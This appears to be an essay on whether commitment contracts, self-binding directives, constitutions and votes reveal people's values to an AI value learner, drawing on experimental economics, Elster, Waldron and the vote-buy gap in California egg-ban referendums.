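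Suppose that he does ask, twenty years later. He may have concluded after years of thought that he was wrong, rather than given in to a craving, and he may never change his mind again. The document is then excellent evidence of what he valued as a young man but poor evidence of what he values now. By contrast, the smoker's contract is good evidence of what she values now if she would sign it again every January. A learner could therefore give a commitment more weight if the person renews it whenever she is calm.

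But renewal doesn't show who should prevail. The nobleman's wife could argue that wealth has corrupted him, which is exactly what he feared. He could answer that it is easy to be generous with land one doesn't yet own. Schelling had a similar doubt about Captain Ahab, who begs the sailors holding him down not to let the blacksmith burn his wound closed. Schelling felt sure that in Ahab's place he would be grateful afterward, but noticed that he was saying so without facing the hot iron. He also admitted that he wrote about getting up in the morning only when he was awake, so the self that would rather stay in bed had no say.

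A person with anorexia is a harder case for the third premise. Suppose she vows to eat almost nothing and tells her assistant to order no food, even if she later begs for it. Her vow has the same form as a dieter's. In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, food would be the temptation and hunger a cost of self-control, and an assistant that followed her commitments would help her starve. Renewing the vow wouldn't protect her, because she may repeat it every morning. Schelling observes that people usually sympathize with abstinence, but that this sympathy falters when the fear of getting fat becomes a phobia. He also warns that if the law enforced such vows, "the wrong self" might make one first.

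Schelling reports Jon Elster's proposal to identify the authentic self as the one that plans ahead. Typically, one self arranges the future to constrain the other, which thinks only about the present episode. This test favors the smoker who signed a contract to quit over the one who wants a cigarette. But when a woman vows not to eat, it also favors the self that made the vow over the hungry self, which makes no long-term plans. Most people would side with the hungry self because they know that she is ill and that the vow could kill her. A learner would have to get such beliefs about her health and what is good for her from somewhere other than the vow.

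Schelling suspected that looking for the authentic self might be a mistake, because both selves can be authentic. If so, the nobleman's wife has to be fair to two men with opposite wishes, and the younger man's signature can't settle the dispute, since he is a party to it.

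## What experiments found about people who bind themselves

In the economic models, people sign a contract only when they expect it to serve their long-run goals. If Dana had signed her gym contract because the clerk was friendly, it would not be evidence of how much she values exercise. If the third premise holds for real people, those who accept a commitment should want its goal more than those who refuse, and should also tend to have the reversing preferences that make binding worthwhile. Economists have tested both predictions by offering commitments to savers, smokers and gym members.

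### Locked savings and deposits against smoking

In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006), Ashraf, Karlan and Yin worked with a rural bank in the Philippines to offer a savings account that clients could not withdraw from until they reached a date or savings goal they had chosen. It paid the same interest as an ordinary account, so someone without self-control problems had little reason to want it. The bank offered it to 710 clients, and 202 (28 percent) opened one.

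Before the offer, clients said whether they would prefer 200 pesos now or 300 in a month, and whether they would prefer 200 pesos in six months or 300 in seven. About 27 percent were more impatient about the near choice than about the distant one, as hyperbolic discounting predicts. Women who answered this way were 15.8 percentage points more likely to open the account. For men the difference was 4.6 points, which could be chance. Similar questions about rice and ice cream didn't predict who opened an account.

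After a year, the savings of clients who received the offer had grown by 411 pesos (about $8) more than those of a control group, or about 80 percent of their starting savings. But half of the accounts never received a second deposit. Some women may also have wanted to keep money from relatives rather than from themselves. Ashraf and colleagues doubt that husbands were the main reason, since married women were no more likely than single women to open an account. Many single women in the region, however, live with their extended families.

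The closest match to our smoker's contract comes from the same bank. In *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) had the bank's staff approach smokers on the street and offer some of them a six-month deposit account. Smokers who then passed a urine test for nicotine got their money back, and the bank gave the other deposits to charity. Of the 781 smokers offered the account, 83 signed. By the end they had deposited about 550 pesos on average, roughly what they would have spent on cigarettes over the six months.

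The signers did want to quit more than the others, at least by their own account.

| Answer before the offer | Signed | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Wants to stop smoking at some point | 86% | 72% |
| Wants to stop now | 29% | 16% |
| Will actually quit within six months | 74% | 48% |

We can use these figures to estimate how much a signature should change a learner's estimate of what a smoker wants. About 12 percent of the smokers who wanted to stop at some point signed, compared with about 6 percent of the rest, so a signature roughly doubles the odds that a smoker wants to stop. If our smoker's contract were only that strong as evidence, her daily smoking would leave only about a one-in-three chance that she wants to quit. Her contract may deserve more weight, because she put $500 at risk, while these smokers could sign up with a deposit of about a dollar. The estimate also assumes that smokers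 were truthful about whether they wanted to stop.

A year after the offer, the bank gave everyone it could find a surprise test, with no deposits at stake. Smokers who had received the offer were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than the control group, whose pass rate was between 9 and 15 percent, depending on how you count people who missed the test. Even a 3.4-point difference means about 27 extra quitters, which is a lot for a contract only 83 people signed. Giné and colleagues suggest that just hearing about the contract may have prompted some smokers to try quitting.

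### Signing and then failing

Two-thirds of the smokers who signed failed the test at six months and lost their deposits. *When Commitment Fails* (John, 2018) found a similar pattern among Philippine savers and compared it with earlier studies.

| People | Commitment | Share who accepted | Share of those who followed through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savers in the Philippines | Make regular deposits or pay a penalty | 27% | 45% |
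| Smokers in the Philippines | Pass a nicotine test or lose a deposit | 11% | 34% |
| Patients with high blood pressure in India | Pay for doctor visits in advance | 14% | 34% |
| Gym members | Never go 14 days without a visit, or lose a deposit | 12% | 63% |
| Drinkers | Receive a payment only when sober | 32–49% | 63% |
| Data-entry workers | Meet a daily target or lose half the day's pay | 36% | 97% |

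The data-entry workers had a lot at stake and set themselves cautious targets. John's savers chose their own penalties, usually about a day's wage. Of these savers, 55 percent defaulted, more than half of them right after opening the account. Most savers either stopped at once or finished, whereas bad luck would have interrupted their plans at various stages. John suggests that many chose penalties too small to overcome their impatience.

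John also measured how well people understood their own impatience, by combining their answers about money now and later with how tempted they said they felt. At a given level of impatience, people with more insight were less likely to sign. When they did sign, they chose higher penalties and defaulted less. Signing may therefore not show that people know themselves well, since many of these signers seem to have had enough insight to want a commitment but too little to choose a good one.

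The contracts had no effect on how often the patients in India saw a doctor, and about two-thirds of those who paid in advance never attended a visit. In *Self-Control and Demand for Preventive Health*, Bai, Handel and colleagues (2017) similarly conclude that many patients were too optimistic about whether the commitment was strong enough, and that such contracts may leave people worse off.

A cynical explanation is that these patients never cared about their blood pressure and that the savers only wanted to get rid of the bank's marketer. This fits the savers who stopped after the first deposit quite well. It is less convincing for the smokers, since even those who failed had made seven deposits on average.

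People can also bind themselves when they don't need to. Ek and Samahita (2023), in *Too much commitment?*, let people pay to have tempting videos removed while they worked. Removal was likely but not certain, so the researchers could see how people who had chosen to pay coped when the videos stayed. A significant share had been too pessimistic about how they would cope and offered too much. Across all participants, though, paying too little for commitment did more harm than paying too much.

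### Contracts to exercise more and to exercise less

In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019) asked 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest to choose between $80 for certain and $80 only if they came at least 12 times in the next four weeks. The second option can never pay more than the first, so the only good reason to choose it is to make oneself exercise. Even so, 49 percent chose it. The share was 64 percent when the target was 8 visits and 32 percent when it was 16.

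Carrera and colleagues gave the contract to some members at random, and those who had wanted it made about 3.5 more gym visits than they otherwise would have. By the usual reasoning, these members knew they tended to skip the gym and wanted help.

But Carrera and colleagues also offered members the reverse contract, which paid $80 only if they went to the gym no more than a set number of times, such as 11. Depending on the target, 27 to 34 percent chose it over a guaranteed $80. Even though some people may sensibly want to exercise less, nobody has a good reason to want both contracts at the same target. Nearly half of those who took the contract to go more also took the one to go less, and people who took either contract were more likely to take the other.

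Members had not simply misread the question. Those who expected to make frequent visits thought they were likely to meet the higher target and unlikely to stay under the lower one, even if they chose both contracts. Only 3.5 percent failed an attention check. Carrera and colleagues think that people overestimate or underestimate what an unfamiliar contract is worth to them, and that some say yes because they like to or feel pressured to.

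Random mistakes matter more when few people want a contract. Suppose that 5 percent of people want one and that everyone picks the wrong option 10 percent of the time. Then 4.5 percent of all people sign because they want the contract, and 9.5 percent sign by mistake. People who want the contract are nine times as likely to sign it as people who don't, but about two-thirds of the signatures are still mistakes.

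To test whether signers had bigger self-control problems, Carrera and colleagues needed a measure that did not depend on the contracts. They asked members how often they expected to come if they earned a reward for each visit, and how much that offer was worth to them. Someone who expects to come 8 times should value an extra dollar per visit at about $8. If she values it at $10, the other $2 reflects how much she values getting herself to the gym more often. By a cautious version of this measure, members would pay $1.78 on average for each additional visit by their future selves.

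So members wanted, on average, to change their behavior, but taking a contract was only a weak sign of which members did. Members who were one standard deviation higher on this measure were only about 3 percentage points more likely to take a contract to go more. Leaving out those who had also taken a contract to go less did not strengthen the relationship, which suggests that removing obvious mistakes may not be enough to clean up such data.

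Most members overestimated how often they would come. Without any reward, they expected to come 11.5 times in four weeks but came 7.2 times. Carrera and colleagues showed a random half of the members a graph of their own past visits. In later rounds, they also told this half that earlier participants had overestimated their attendance by about one visit a week. Getting both pieces of information made members place a higher value on rewards for going, as one would expect if they had become more aware of their weakness. But it also made them less likely to take the contracts, seemingly because they realized they might miss the target and lose the $80.

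Carrera and colleagues, who judge welfare by long-run utility, estimate that the contracts left the people who accepted them worse off by an average of $7.91, $18.69 and $10.51 for targets of 8, 12 and 16 visits, respectively. Much of the loss is forfeited money, since 35 percent of those who wanted and received the 12-visit contract missed the target. If the money is left out, the health benefits slightly outweighed the effort. But paying every member $1.90 per visit would raise attendance by the same amount on average and do more good. Such a payment encourages everyone every day, whereas a contract affects only those who sign, mainly as the deadline approaches.

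A member may therefore want to exercise more but sign a contract that is bad for her. An assistant might correctly infer her goal from her signature, yet harm her by steering her toward more such contracts.

The result may not carry over fully to our smoker. The members were risking $80 that the researchers had offered them, and people are less willing to sign when their own money is at stake. But the members were also well educated and good with numbers, so other people may make more mistakes. Carrera and colleagues also found that only 17 of 33 studies of commitment contracts mentioned that confusion, social pressure or a wish to please the researchers might explain why people signed.

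### Why so few people bind themselves

Few people buy commitment contracts outside experiments. Caplan takes this as support for the cynic's theory of addiction. He argues that drinkers and smokers who truly wanted to stop would gladly pay for something that made them stop, and since hardly any do, he infers that most prefer to keep drinking or smoking.

Laibson (2015), in *Why Don't Present-Biased Agents Make Commitments?*, agrees that people rarely make commitments but explains it differently. The standard model of impatience predicts that people will want them, which he calls a problem "since we see so little of it." He worked out when someone who procrastinates would pay for a deadline. This depends on how much the value of her time varies from day to day, how much she loses by delaying, how well she foresees her own procrastination, and how much the commitment itself costs. With realistic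 numbers, the disadvantages of binding herself often outweigh the benefits she sees in it, so demand for commitment is the exception even among people who procrastinate.

Carrera and colleagues extended this argument. In one of their examples, the effort of going to the gym varies at random and outweighs the benefits on at least a fifth of days. Nobody who thinks she gives future utility at least 80 percent of its proper weight would want a contract under those conditions. The gym members put their own figure at 84 percent on average, although their behavior suggested 55 percent. With enough uncertainty, people who see themselves as more impatient find contracts less attractive because they expect to pay the penalty more often, so the people who most need help may be the ones who refuse it.

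The smoking study also counts against Caplan's inference. Seventy-two percent of the smokers who turned down the contract said they wanted to stop someday. Caplan would reply that people can say this without meaning it, but in the largest group of smokers, 18 percent of those who refused the contract and later took the surprise test passed it, compared with 14 percent of those who were never offered the contract. If refusing showed that a smoker was content to smoke, we would expect the refusers to have passed less often than the smokers who got no offer.

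People also bind themselves without contracts. *Private Paternalism, the Commitment Puzzle, and Model-Free Equilibrium* (Laibson, 2018) lists website-blocking software and deleting a distracting app among the common forms of commitment, and tentatively includes buying a pint of ice cream instead of a gallon. Laibson adds that people may join organizations whose members have been happy in the past, and so end up under helpful restrictions they never asked for. An employer's pension plan could work this way. A learner that counted only contracts would miss such cases, although someone who did not choose the restriction itself gives weaker evidence of wanting it.

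Some people pay to restrict their own choices when the restriction is cheap and easy to understand. In a laboratory experiment by Toussaert, people doing a tedious task could block their own access to a tempting story. By John's count, 38 percent did so when it was free and 26 percent when it cost them something.

Laibson's explanation preserves the idea of inner conflict. But if people in conflict with themselves seldom sign commitments, and many who sign are confused, then high demand in an experiment supports the third premise less than it first seemed to.

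### Commitments by people with experience

People should make fewer mistakes about an unfamiliar contract with practice, and Carrera and colleagues report that the data-entry workers did. Workers who showed more signs of inconsistent preferences were more likely to choose the contract that penalized low output, but only after they had encountered such contracts repeatedly.

In the study of locked savings, 110 accounts reached their chosen date within a year, and the owners of 109 left the money in place under a new commitment. This is limited evidence that people who knew the product approved of it, because half of all the accounts held only the opening deposit of 100 pesos, and many of these clients may not have bothered to collect it. The six clients who reached a target amount provide better evidence. All of them moved the money into a new locked account, even though some of them had enough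 to earn a higher rate on the bank's other deposits.

Newer research directly examines how stable the wish for commitment is. In *How Robust is Commitment Demand?*, Suchy and Toussaert (2024) plan to ask users of a food-ordering platform about their meal preferences twice, each time by ranking, by price and by simple choices. If people wanted to rule out a meal under one method but not another, that wish would be poor evidence of what they value. In a pilot with 58 people, Coutts and Toussaert tried out a design for studying how naivety and uncertainty affect demand for commitment.

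Some people with bipolar disorder have unusually good reasons to bind themselves, because they have been through several episodes and know how illness changes their judgment. A self-binding directive is a document in which such a person asks, while well, to be treated during a future episode even if she refuses at the time. In *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (2021), Gergel and colleagues analyzed the written answers of 565 people in Britain who reported having the diagnosis. Eighty-two percent supported these directives, and most supporters explained that their thinking becomes distorted when they are ill.

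These people have experienced both states of mind, unlike John's savers, who were trying a new product. They also gave a reason for trusting one state over the other, which a signature alone doesn't provide. But they were answering an online survey that committed them to nothing, rather than signing a document that could put them in a hospital against their will, so the cynic's doubt applies to them too. About 12 percent rejected the idea. Some of them thought directives might violate human rights, and others thought their views when ill are also valid.

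## Whether constitutions are a form of self-binding

Someone with bipolar disorder who writes a self-binding directive sets restraints that will later apply to themselves. The fourth premise of the case for commitments is that laws and constitutions work the same way, with a whole society binding itself. If the premise is wrong, a value learner may still learn something from a constitution, but the constitution lacks what made the smoker's contract credible, which was that she risked her own money to control her own conduct.

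### Ulysses, his ropes and his crew

In Homer's *Odyssey*, the Sirens' song lures sailors to their deaths. Ulysses wants to hear it and survive, so he plugs his crew's ears with wax, has them tie him to the mast, and orders them not to release him however much he begs. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), the political theorist Jon Elster quotes Spinoza's seventeenth-century comparison of kings with Ulysses. A king tells his judges to apply the law even against his own commands, so a judge who later defies him is carrying out his considered wish.

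Elster's earlier book, *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), argued that people who are weak-willed and know it can still act rationally by indirect means. He held that precommitment has to work through something in the outside world, because someone who keeps breaking her resolutions can't rely on another one. He also suggested in passing that democracies bind themselves. If voters could dismiss their representatives at any moment, policy would keep changing direction, so holding elections at fixed intervals may be a way for the electorate to protect itself against its own impulsiveness.

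By 2000, Elster had largely changed his mind about whether constitutions are a form of self-binding. In *Preface and Acknowledgments*, Elster (2000) credits the historian Jens Arup Seip's remark that people in politics "never try to bind themselves, only to bind others." Elster finds this too stark, but closer to the truth than the view that constitution-making is essentially self-binding. He points out that Ulysses bound himself but also stopped his rowers' ears.

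In *Ulises revisitado*, Elster concedes that he was wrong to use elections as an example of self-binding. He had noticed that fixed terms might steady a democracy and inferred, without evidence, that voters adopted them for that purpose. No electorate has ever made such a decision, and if voters can't recall their representatives at will, the reason probably has more to do with the politicians' motives.

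A value learner could easily mistake a rule's effect for its purpose. Norway requires one parliament to propose a constitutional amendment and a later one to adopt it. The delay may protect the country from a passing impulse, but Elster is certain that nobody introduced rules of this kind to deal with preferences that reverse over time. Such an effect can make a rule worth having, but the learner can infer little from it about what the people who wrote the rule wanted.

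Elster also doubts that a society can bind itself securely. Someone who inherits a fortune can put it in a certificate that she can't cash for a year, but a society has almost no outside party to enforce its commitments, except perhaps a body such as the International Monetary Fund. Levinson (2011), in *Parchment and Politics*, likewise asks what the equivalent of Ulysses's ropes could be for a political community. Most constitutions only make change difficult, and people can always act outside them. Tocqueville, who served on the committee that drafted France's constitution of 1848, thought tight restraints might backfire. He compared the French to lunatics whom one should avoid tying up, in case the ropes enrage them.

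For a value learner, the weakness of a constitution's constraints is a smaller problem than the question of whom they bind. A smoker who signs a contract to quit can still light a cigarette, but the contract is evidence of her values because she accepted a penalty for smoking. If Seip is right, a constitution binds other people, as if she had signed the contract on her neighbor's behalf.

### Rules that let a people decide

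Holmes (1988), in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, asks why a constitution from two centuries ago should have so much power over people today. According to Kis (2009), in *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited*, Holmes answers that a collection of individuals can't decide anything together until they have settled how to decide. If the voting rules were open to challenge at every vote, the losers could always demand a rule under which they would have won. Founders who make the procedure hard to change therefore enable later generations to govern themselves, and would have reason to do so even if those generations were perfectly rational. Holmes compares such rules to grammar, which makes it possible to say things.

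In *Passions and Constraint*, Holmes (1997) makes a similar case for limits on officials. Such limits can help a state concentrate on particular problems and mobilize resources for common purposes. In a review of the same title, St. John contrasts this practical argument with theories that use individual rights to justify limits on majorities.

Holmes's defense of constitutions is good, but it makes them worse evidence of values. A rule that half of parliament must be present for a vote is compatible with almost any set of values, just as grammar reveals little about what a speaker wants to say. Waldron (1998), in *Precommitment and Disagreement*, separates precommitment from settling a procedure in advance. A procedure allows whatever decision comes out of it, whereas people precommit to rule out particular decisions, as the smoker did. The fourth premise therefore has to rest on provisions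 that rule something out, such as a right that no ordinary majority may override.

Waldron denies that these provisions resemble Ulysses's ropes either. Ulysses is one man who knows the song will cloud his judgment, whereas citizens disagree about rights in good faith, even when they are calm. Suppose a country's founders protect political speech, and a later majority wants to cap campaign spending. Some citizens think the cap violates the right, and others think it keeps elections fair. Waldron sees no reason to treat the founders' majority as the people's genuine voice and the later majority as bewitched. *Who Will Decide Ulisses' Future?* summarizes the objection as a conflict between equally legitimate convictions, neither of which is irrational.

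On Estlund's reading, Waldron concludes that reasonable disagreement is so broad and deep that nothing can justify letting judges limit what majorities decide. A value learner can set that conclusion aside, because it has to work out what people value, not who should decide. But it needs Waldron's observation that the conflict is between different people. If the learner treated a vote to exceed the spending cap as a lapse, like the smoker's next cigarette, it would take the founders' side in an ongoing dispute.

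Waldron adds that outbreaks of public hysteria are brief, so a delay before the vote would deal with them without permanently limiting majorities. This suggests that a rule's intended duration is a rough test of whether it is self-binding. Someone who fears her own bad moods has reason to want a cooling-off period, but if she wants a rule to last forever, she is probably worried about people who will disagree with her even when they are calm.

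Constitutions also require more interpretation than the exact orders Ulysses gave his crew, because judges have to apply abstract phrases such as "cruel and unusual punishments." Waldron compares the judges to a friend who holds a drinker's car keys and must decide at midnight whether to return them. A court's ruling therefore reflects the judges' views as well as the founders', and a learner that reads rulings as the founders' commitments would attribute some of the judges' views to the founders.

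Kis accepts that citizens disagree but argues that they can still have good reason to bind themselves, because some procedures produce better decisions than others. He begins with a theorem by Condorcet. Suppose a group must choose between two options, and each member independently has a 55 percent chance of picking the correct one. The majority will be right about 84 percent of the time in a group of 101 and almost always in a group of 1,001. If a common misconception lowers each member's chance to 45 percent, the majority will be right only 16 percent of the time in the smaller group and almost never in the larger one.

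Kis thinks large electorates run this risk. One vote among millions almost never decides the outcome, so voters have little reason to study a complicated question. Representatives have more time, paid advisers and a realistic chance of casting the deciding vote. Citizens could therefore sensibly commit themselves to representative government without expecting anyone to act irrationally. Kis hopes to defend courts on similar grounds.

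If he is right, a people can bind itself despite its disagreements, but doing so shows only that it wants sound decisions and fair treatment. A citizen who accepts parliament's authority but thinks its latest law is a mistake has given the learner no evidence that she values what the law protects.

### Who restrains whom

Laws that look alike on paper can restrain very different people.

| Who restrains whom | Provision | What it could reveal |
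|---|---|---|
| A majority restrains itself | In 1989–90, Hungary's constitution-makers created a court that could strike down parliament's laws | Distrust of its own later decisions |
| Citizens' representatives restrain an official | France's 1791 constitution barred the king from bringing troops within about 59 km of the legislature without its consent | What the representatives feared from him |
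| One generation restrains the next | Germany's constitution puts the core of its basic rights and its federal structure beyond amendment | What the founders wanted to last |
| A ruling group restrains the excluded | The US Constitution barred Congress from banning the import of enslaved people before 1808 | What the ruling group wanted from others |

Elster counts the Hungarian court as explicit self-binding, whereas Romania's constituent assembly made it possible to overturn its constitutional court's decisions. He also counts the Czech decision in 1992 to bar the government from running the central bank, because the government came from the same parliamentary majority that imposed the restraint. These cases are the closest to the smoker's contract, but a majority that expects to lose the next election has a selfish reason to strengthen a court, since the court will mostly restrain its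 opponents. A learner would therefore have to find out what the majority expected when it voted.

Elster gives an example of how a majority can bind others under the guise of binding itself. Suppose 51 percent of a constituent assembly favors strong property rights but fears that this view will soon be unpopular. It adopts the rights by simple majority and requires a two-thirds majority to repeal them. The rights will then survive even if support falls to 34 percent. A learner that took the two-thirds requirement as a sign of broad agreement would overestimate support for the rights at the time of adoption, and would overestimate it by more if support later fell.

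The French rule arose after Louis XVI gathered troops around the assembly at Versailles in July 1789 and ordered another regiment toward Paris in September. The king had a veto under the constitution but none over the constitution itself, so he did not impose the rule on himself. The rule is good evidence that the assembly did not want soldiers to disperse it. But the king, not the assembly, gave up the power, so the rule lacks the sacrifice that would make a self-imposed restraint especially credible. Citizens do give something up when they deny officials a power that might be useful in an emergency, so a learner could give such restraints more weight.

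Few people now alive had any part in adopting Germany's constitution in 1949. Many may share its founders' values, but the ban on amending certain clauses doesn't show that they do. Elster also notes that the article listing the protected clauses does not list itself, so a later parliament might try to repeal that article first and then amend whatever it liked.

The clause on the slave trade shows why a value learner should not equate a rule's rigidity with the depth of the values behind it. The framers barred any amendment of the clause before 1808, so a learner that equated the two would rank the trade among the country's most cherished values. The people whom the clause harmed most had no vote. Kis holds that people whom the law denies equal standing are not partners in self-government but are merely ruled by others. Such a law is evidence of how some people treated others, not of the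 values of the people it excluded.

When few people can vote, a majority in the assembly can represent a minority of the population, and it may try to bind future voters before they get the vote. Elster cites Thornton Anderson's argument that the American framers did this when they protected property from the propertyless majorities they expected.

Waldron points out that a people could adopt undemocratic policies by a democratic vote, but the vote would not make those policies any more democratic. *A Twofold Account of the Democratic Status of Constitutional Rights* (González-Ricoy, 2013) defends precommitment theories against this criticism and proposes conditions that rights must meet to count as democratic.

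A single law can also fit several categories. The town's smoking ban restrains both the smoker, who voted for it, and her neighbors who voted against it, but it is self-binding only for its supporters.

### Constitutions that people keep rewriting

Most democracies don't have the kind of hard-to-change constitution that the comparison with Ulysses suggests. In *Constitutions Unentrenched*, Versteeg and Zackin (2016) found that most democratic national and state constitutions are now revised often. They conclude that these documents are poorly suited to protecting broad principles against future change, a purpose that many constitutional theorists consider central.

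Versteeg and Zackin also looked at when different regions gave up rigid constitutions and at the politics of each change. In every case, they found, constitution-makers wrote highly specific texts and kept updating them as circumstances changed, because they wanted to leave less discretion to the people who interpret and carry out the constitution. For example, a clause that promises free schooling from age six to sixteen leaves judges and ministers much less discretion than one that promises "adequate schooling," but the country will have to amend it if it wants children to start at five.

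Constitutions of this kind mainly restrain officials, as if Ulysses had kept giving his crew more exact orders instead of having himself tied to the mast. In one respect they are still closer to the original story than a rigid constitution is. Their precise clauses leave judges less to interpret, which reduces Waldron's worry about judges' independent judgment. They also give a value learner more detailed and more recent evidence than an old statement of principle does. But the learner should treat this evidence like any other instruction from the people who wrote it, without giving it extra weight for self-restraint.

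Frequent amendment can also free officials from control. Elster reports that India's parliament regularly amended the constitution after the supreme court struck down laws, and that Austria's parliament has done the same. Elster thinks this violates constitutionalism even though it follows the constitution's own rules. A learner would therefore need to know who makes the amendments. Voters who approve a more specific clause in a referendum may be giving orders to officials, but a governing party that rewrites a clause after losing in court is removing a restraint on itself.

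A law that is easy to change can still restrain people a little. In his 1979 book, Elster considered a smoker who tells his friends that he will quit. He can still smoke, but he will hear sarcastic comments if he does. Similarly, a parliament that has to amend a constitution in public can't drop a restraint quietly. But this deterrent is small, so a parliament's willingness to accept it is only weak evidence of how much it values the restraint.

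### Whether continued consent is enough

Instead of appealing to the founders, a defender of the fourth premise could appeal to people today. They could repeal the rule and haven't, so perhaps they endorse it. In his 1979 book, Elster made an objection about individuals that applies here. Someone who prefers to stay in a situation may never have chosen to enter it from among all the alternatives.

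A rule's survival is stronger evidence that the majority supports it when the rule is easier to repeal. Suppose that a rule always survives if the majority supports it, and that a majority that opposes it repeals it within ten years 90 percent of the time where amendment is easy, but only 10 percent of the time where amendment is hard. A learner that starts with even odds of majority support and sees the rule survive for ten years should then put the probability of support at about 91 percent where amendment is easy and 53 percent where it is hard.

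| Amendment procedure | Chance that an unwanted rule survives | Probability that the majority supports a surviving rule |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 10% | 91% |
| Hard | 90% | 53% |

The more tightly a rule binds people, the less its survival shows that they still want it. The survival of a loosely binding rule is good evidence of consent but poor evidence of self-restraint, since people could have dropped the rule whenever it became inconvenient. The fourth premise requires evidence of both consent and self-restraint, which a single rule can rarely provide.

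Regular renewal might help, as it would if the smoker signed a new contract every January. Thomas Jefferson thought that no generation had the right to bind the next, so constitutions should expire. Pennsylvania's constitution of 1776 came close to this. It had voters elect a Council of Censors every seven years, which could propose amendments to a special convention. Poland's constitution of 1791 called for a constitutional assembly every twenty-five years but lasted only two years. Elster knows of no country that has carried out a plan for regular conventions, so there is little evidence on whether people would renew such rules thoughtfully or out of habit.

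Rubenfeld argues that a democratic nation governs itself by laying down lasting commitments and living up to them over time, rather than by following the present will of the people. On this view, today's citizens take part in a project that began before they were born, which could explain why they ought to respect an old constitution. But a learner can't infer what citizens value from their part in the project unless they see it as their own, and some may see it as somebody else's.

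A value learner would learn most from cases where a majority would gain by breaking a rule and has the votes to change it, but leaves it alone. For example, a governing party might accept a court ruling that blocks a policy it cares about, even though it could amend the constitution to overrule the court. Elster observes that in countries with long constitutional traditions, strong political conventions can discourage politicians from changing the constitution for short-term or partisan ends, partly because they could lose the next election. In that case, their restraint may be better evidence of the voters' values than of their own. Either way, the learner would be judging from people's behavior under temptation which laws express their values.

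## When votes and purchases disagree

In 2008, about 63 percent of California voters approved a ban on small cages for egg-laying hens. Lusk's *Why don't people vote like they shop?* reports that 90 to 95 percent of the eggs Californians bought at the time came from hens in such cages. Economists call this difference the vote-buy gap.

A person can vote for the ban and still buy the eggs without being insincere or weak-willed, because the two choices have different consequences. A learner that judged laws by people's conduct would nevertheless infer that most of these voters didn't mean their vote. A defender of commitments might instead attribute the gap to akrasia, and say that the voters meant it but gave in to temptation in the shop.

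### Shopping alone and voting together

Suppose 100 shoppers all buy eggs from caged hens. Switching to cage-free eggs costs a shopper 1. Each switch improves some hens' lives, and every shopper values that improvement at 0.02. The table shows the result for one shopper, depending on how many people switch along with her.

| Shoppers who switch, including her | Value to her of the hens' better lives | Her cost | Net result for her |
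|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 1 | −0.98 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 1 | −0.90 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 1 | 0 |
| 100 | 2.00 | 1 | +1.00 |

She loses 0.98 if she switches alone, so she buys caged eggs. A ban would make everyone switch and leave her 1 better off, so she votes for it. She has the same preferences in the shop and in the voting booth. A voluntary agreement would be fragile, because even if the other 99 kept to it, she could go back to caged eggs, save 1 and lose only 0.02. Seip's remark that people in politics only try to bind others would not explain her vote. She accepts a restraint on herself because it also restrains the other 99.

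IRL would learn almost nothing about this value from her purchases. In the Boltzmann model with β = 1, she buys cage-free eggs 27.3 percent of the time, while a shopper who doesn't care about hens and would lose 1 by switching buys them 26.9 percent of the time. A learner would need to observe roughly 50,000 purchases to tell the two shoppers apart with much confidence, even if it were given the exact cost of switching.

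Her vote adds a great deal of evidence about her values if she votes for the result she prefers. Let v be the value she places on each switch. If she makes no random errors, her purchases show that v is less than 1, and her vote shows that 100v is more than 1, so v lies between 0.01 and 1. The smoker's vote for her town's ban could have a similar explanation, since the air in the bar would hardly improve if she quit alone.

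Votes and purchases have disagreed on products other than eggs. Vukina, Oh and Moschini (2025), in *Animal Welfare Ballot Initiatives and the Vote-Buy Gap*, cite a 1976 Michigan referendum in which 64 percent of voters chose to require refundable deposits on beer and soft drink containers. At the time, returnable containers made up less than 15 percent of beer purchases and less than 25 percent of soft drink purchases.

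### Voting as cheap expression

The opposing explanation is that self-interest should matter less in the voting booth because a single vote almost never decides a large election. *Voting and Causal Responsibility* (2014) contrasts voting with shopping, where a person's choice usually determines what she gets. In *Democracy and Decision* (1994), Brennan and Lomasky conclude that even fully rational voters won't consistently vote for the outcomes they prefer. In their "expressive" theory, people vote to express something, much as fans cheer at a game.

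We can write the value of a yes vote to the voter as

pB + E

where p is the chance that her vote decides the result, B is what the ban is worth to her, and E is the satisfaction she gets from voting yes. Suppose the ban would cost her $20, so B is −$20, and p is one in ten million. The expected cost of voting yes is then two ten-thousandths of a cent. If voting for hens gives her a pleasant feeling worth one cent, she will vote for a ban that she would reject if the choice were hers alone.

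Under this theory, votes can make people look either kinder or more malicious than they are. In a passage reproduced in *Quotation of the Day* (2019), Brennan and Lomasky predict "extremes of expression, both altruistic and malicious," and suggest that a secret ballot may particularly encourage malice. A learner therefore couldn't correct for expressive voting by assuming that voters are a little more selfish than their votes suggest.

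Even when p is small, a person may also vote for the sake of the result. Gelman (2024), in *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive*, recalls his work with Edlin and Kaplan on voting as a rational way to improve other people's lives. The same reasoning can apply to hens. If a voter values the ban at one cent for each of 15 million hens, the total is $150,000, and a one-in-ten-million chance of bringing it about is worth 1.5 cents. That is far more than her expected cost and about as much as the pleasant feeling is worth.

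A learner can infer different things from her vote under each explanation. If she votes for the result, her vote shows that she would accept the ban's drawbacks in return for its benefits. If she votes to express herself, her vote may still show what she admires, since nobody sees a secret ballot. But it doesn't show what she would give up for it.

### Ballots and egg sales

In 2018, California voted on a stricter measure to ban the sale of eggs from caged hens. Vukina and colleagues matched the results in 18,837 precincts with sales records from local shops. On average, 62 percent of voters supported the ban, but cage-free eggs, which cost $1.37 more per dozen, made up only 15 percent of eggs sold.

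Vukina and colleagues explain the gap with a model much like the example of the 100 shoppers, except that people differ in how much they care about hens and some don't care at all. As the model predicts, the gap was wider where cage-free eggs cost relatively more and narrower where more voters belonged to right-leaning parties. The researchers used membership in those parties as a sign of less concern for animals. A 19-point increase in the share of right-leaning voters went with a gap about 11 points narrower.

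These results don't rule out expressive voting. A higher price would discourage people from buying cage-free eggs whatever their reasons for voting, and conservative voters might get less satisfaction from expressing support for a ban. The records are also by precinct, so they don't show whether the same people bought caged eggs and voted to ban them.

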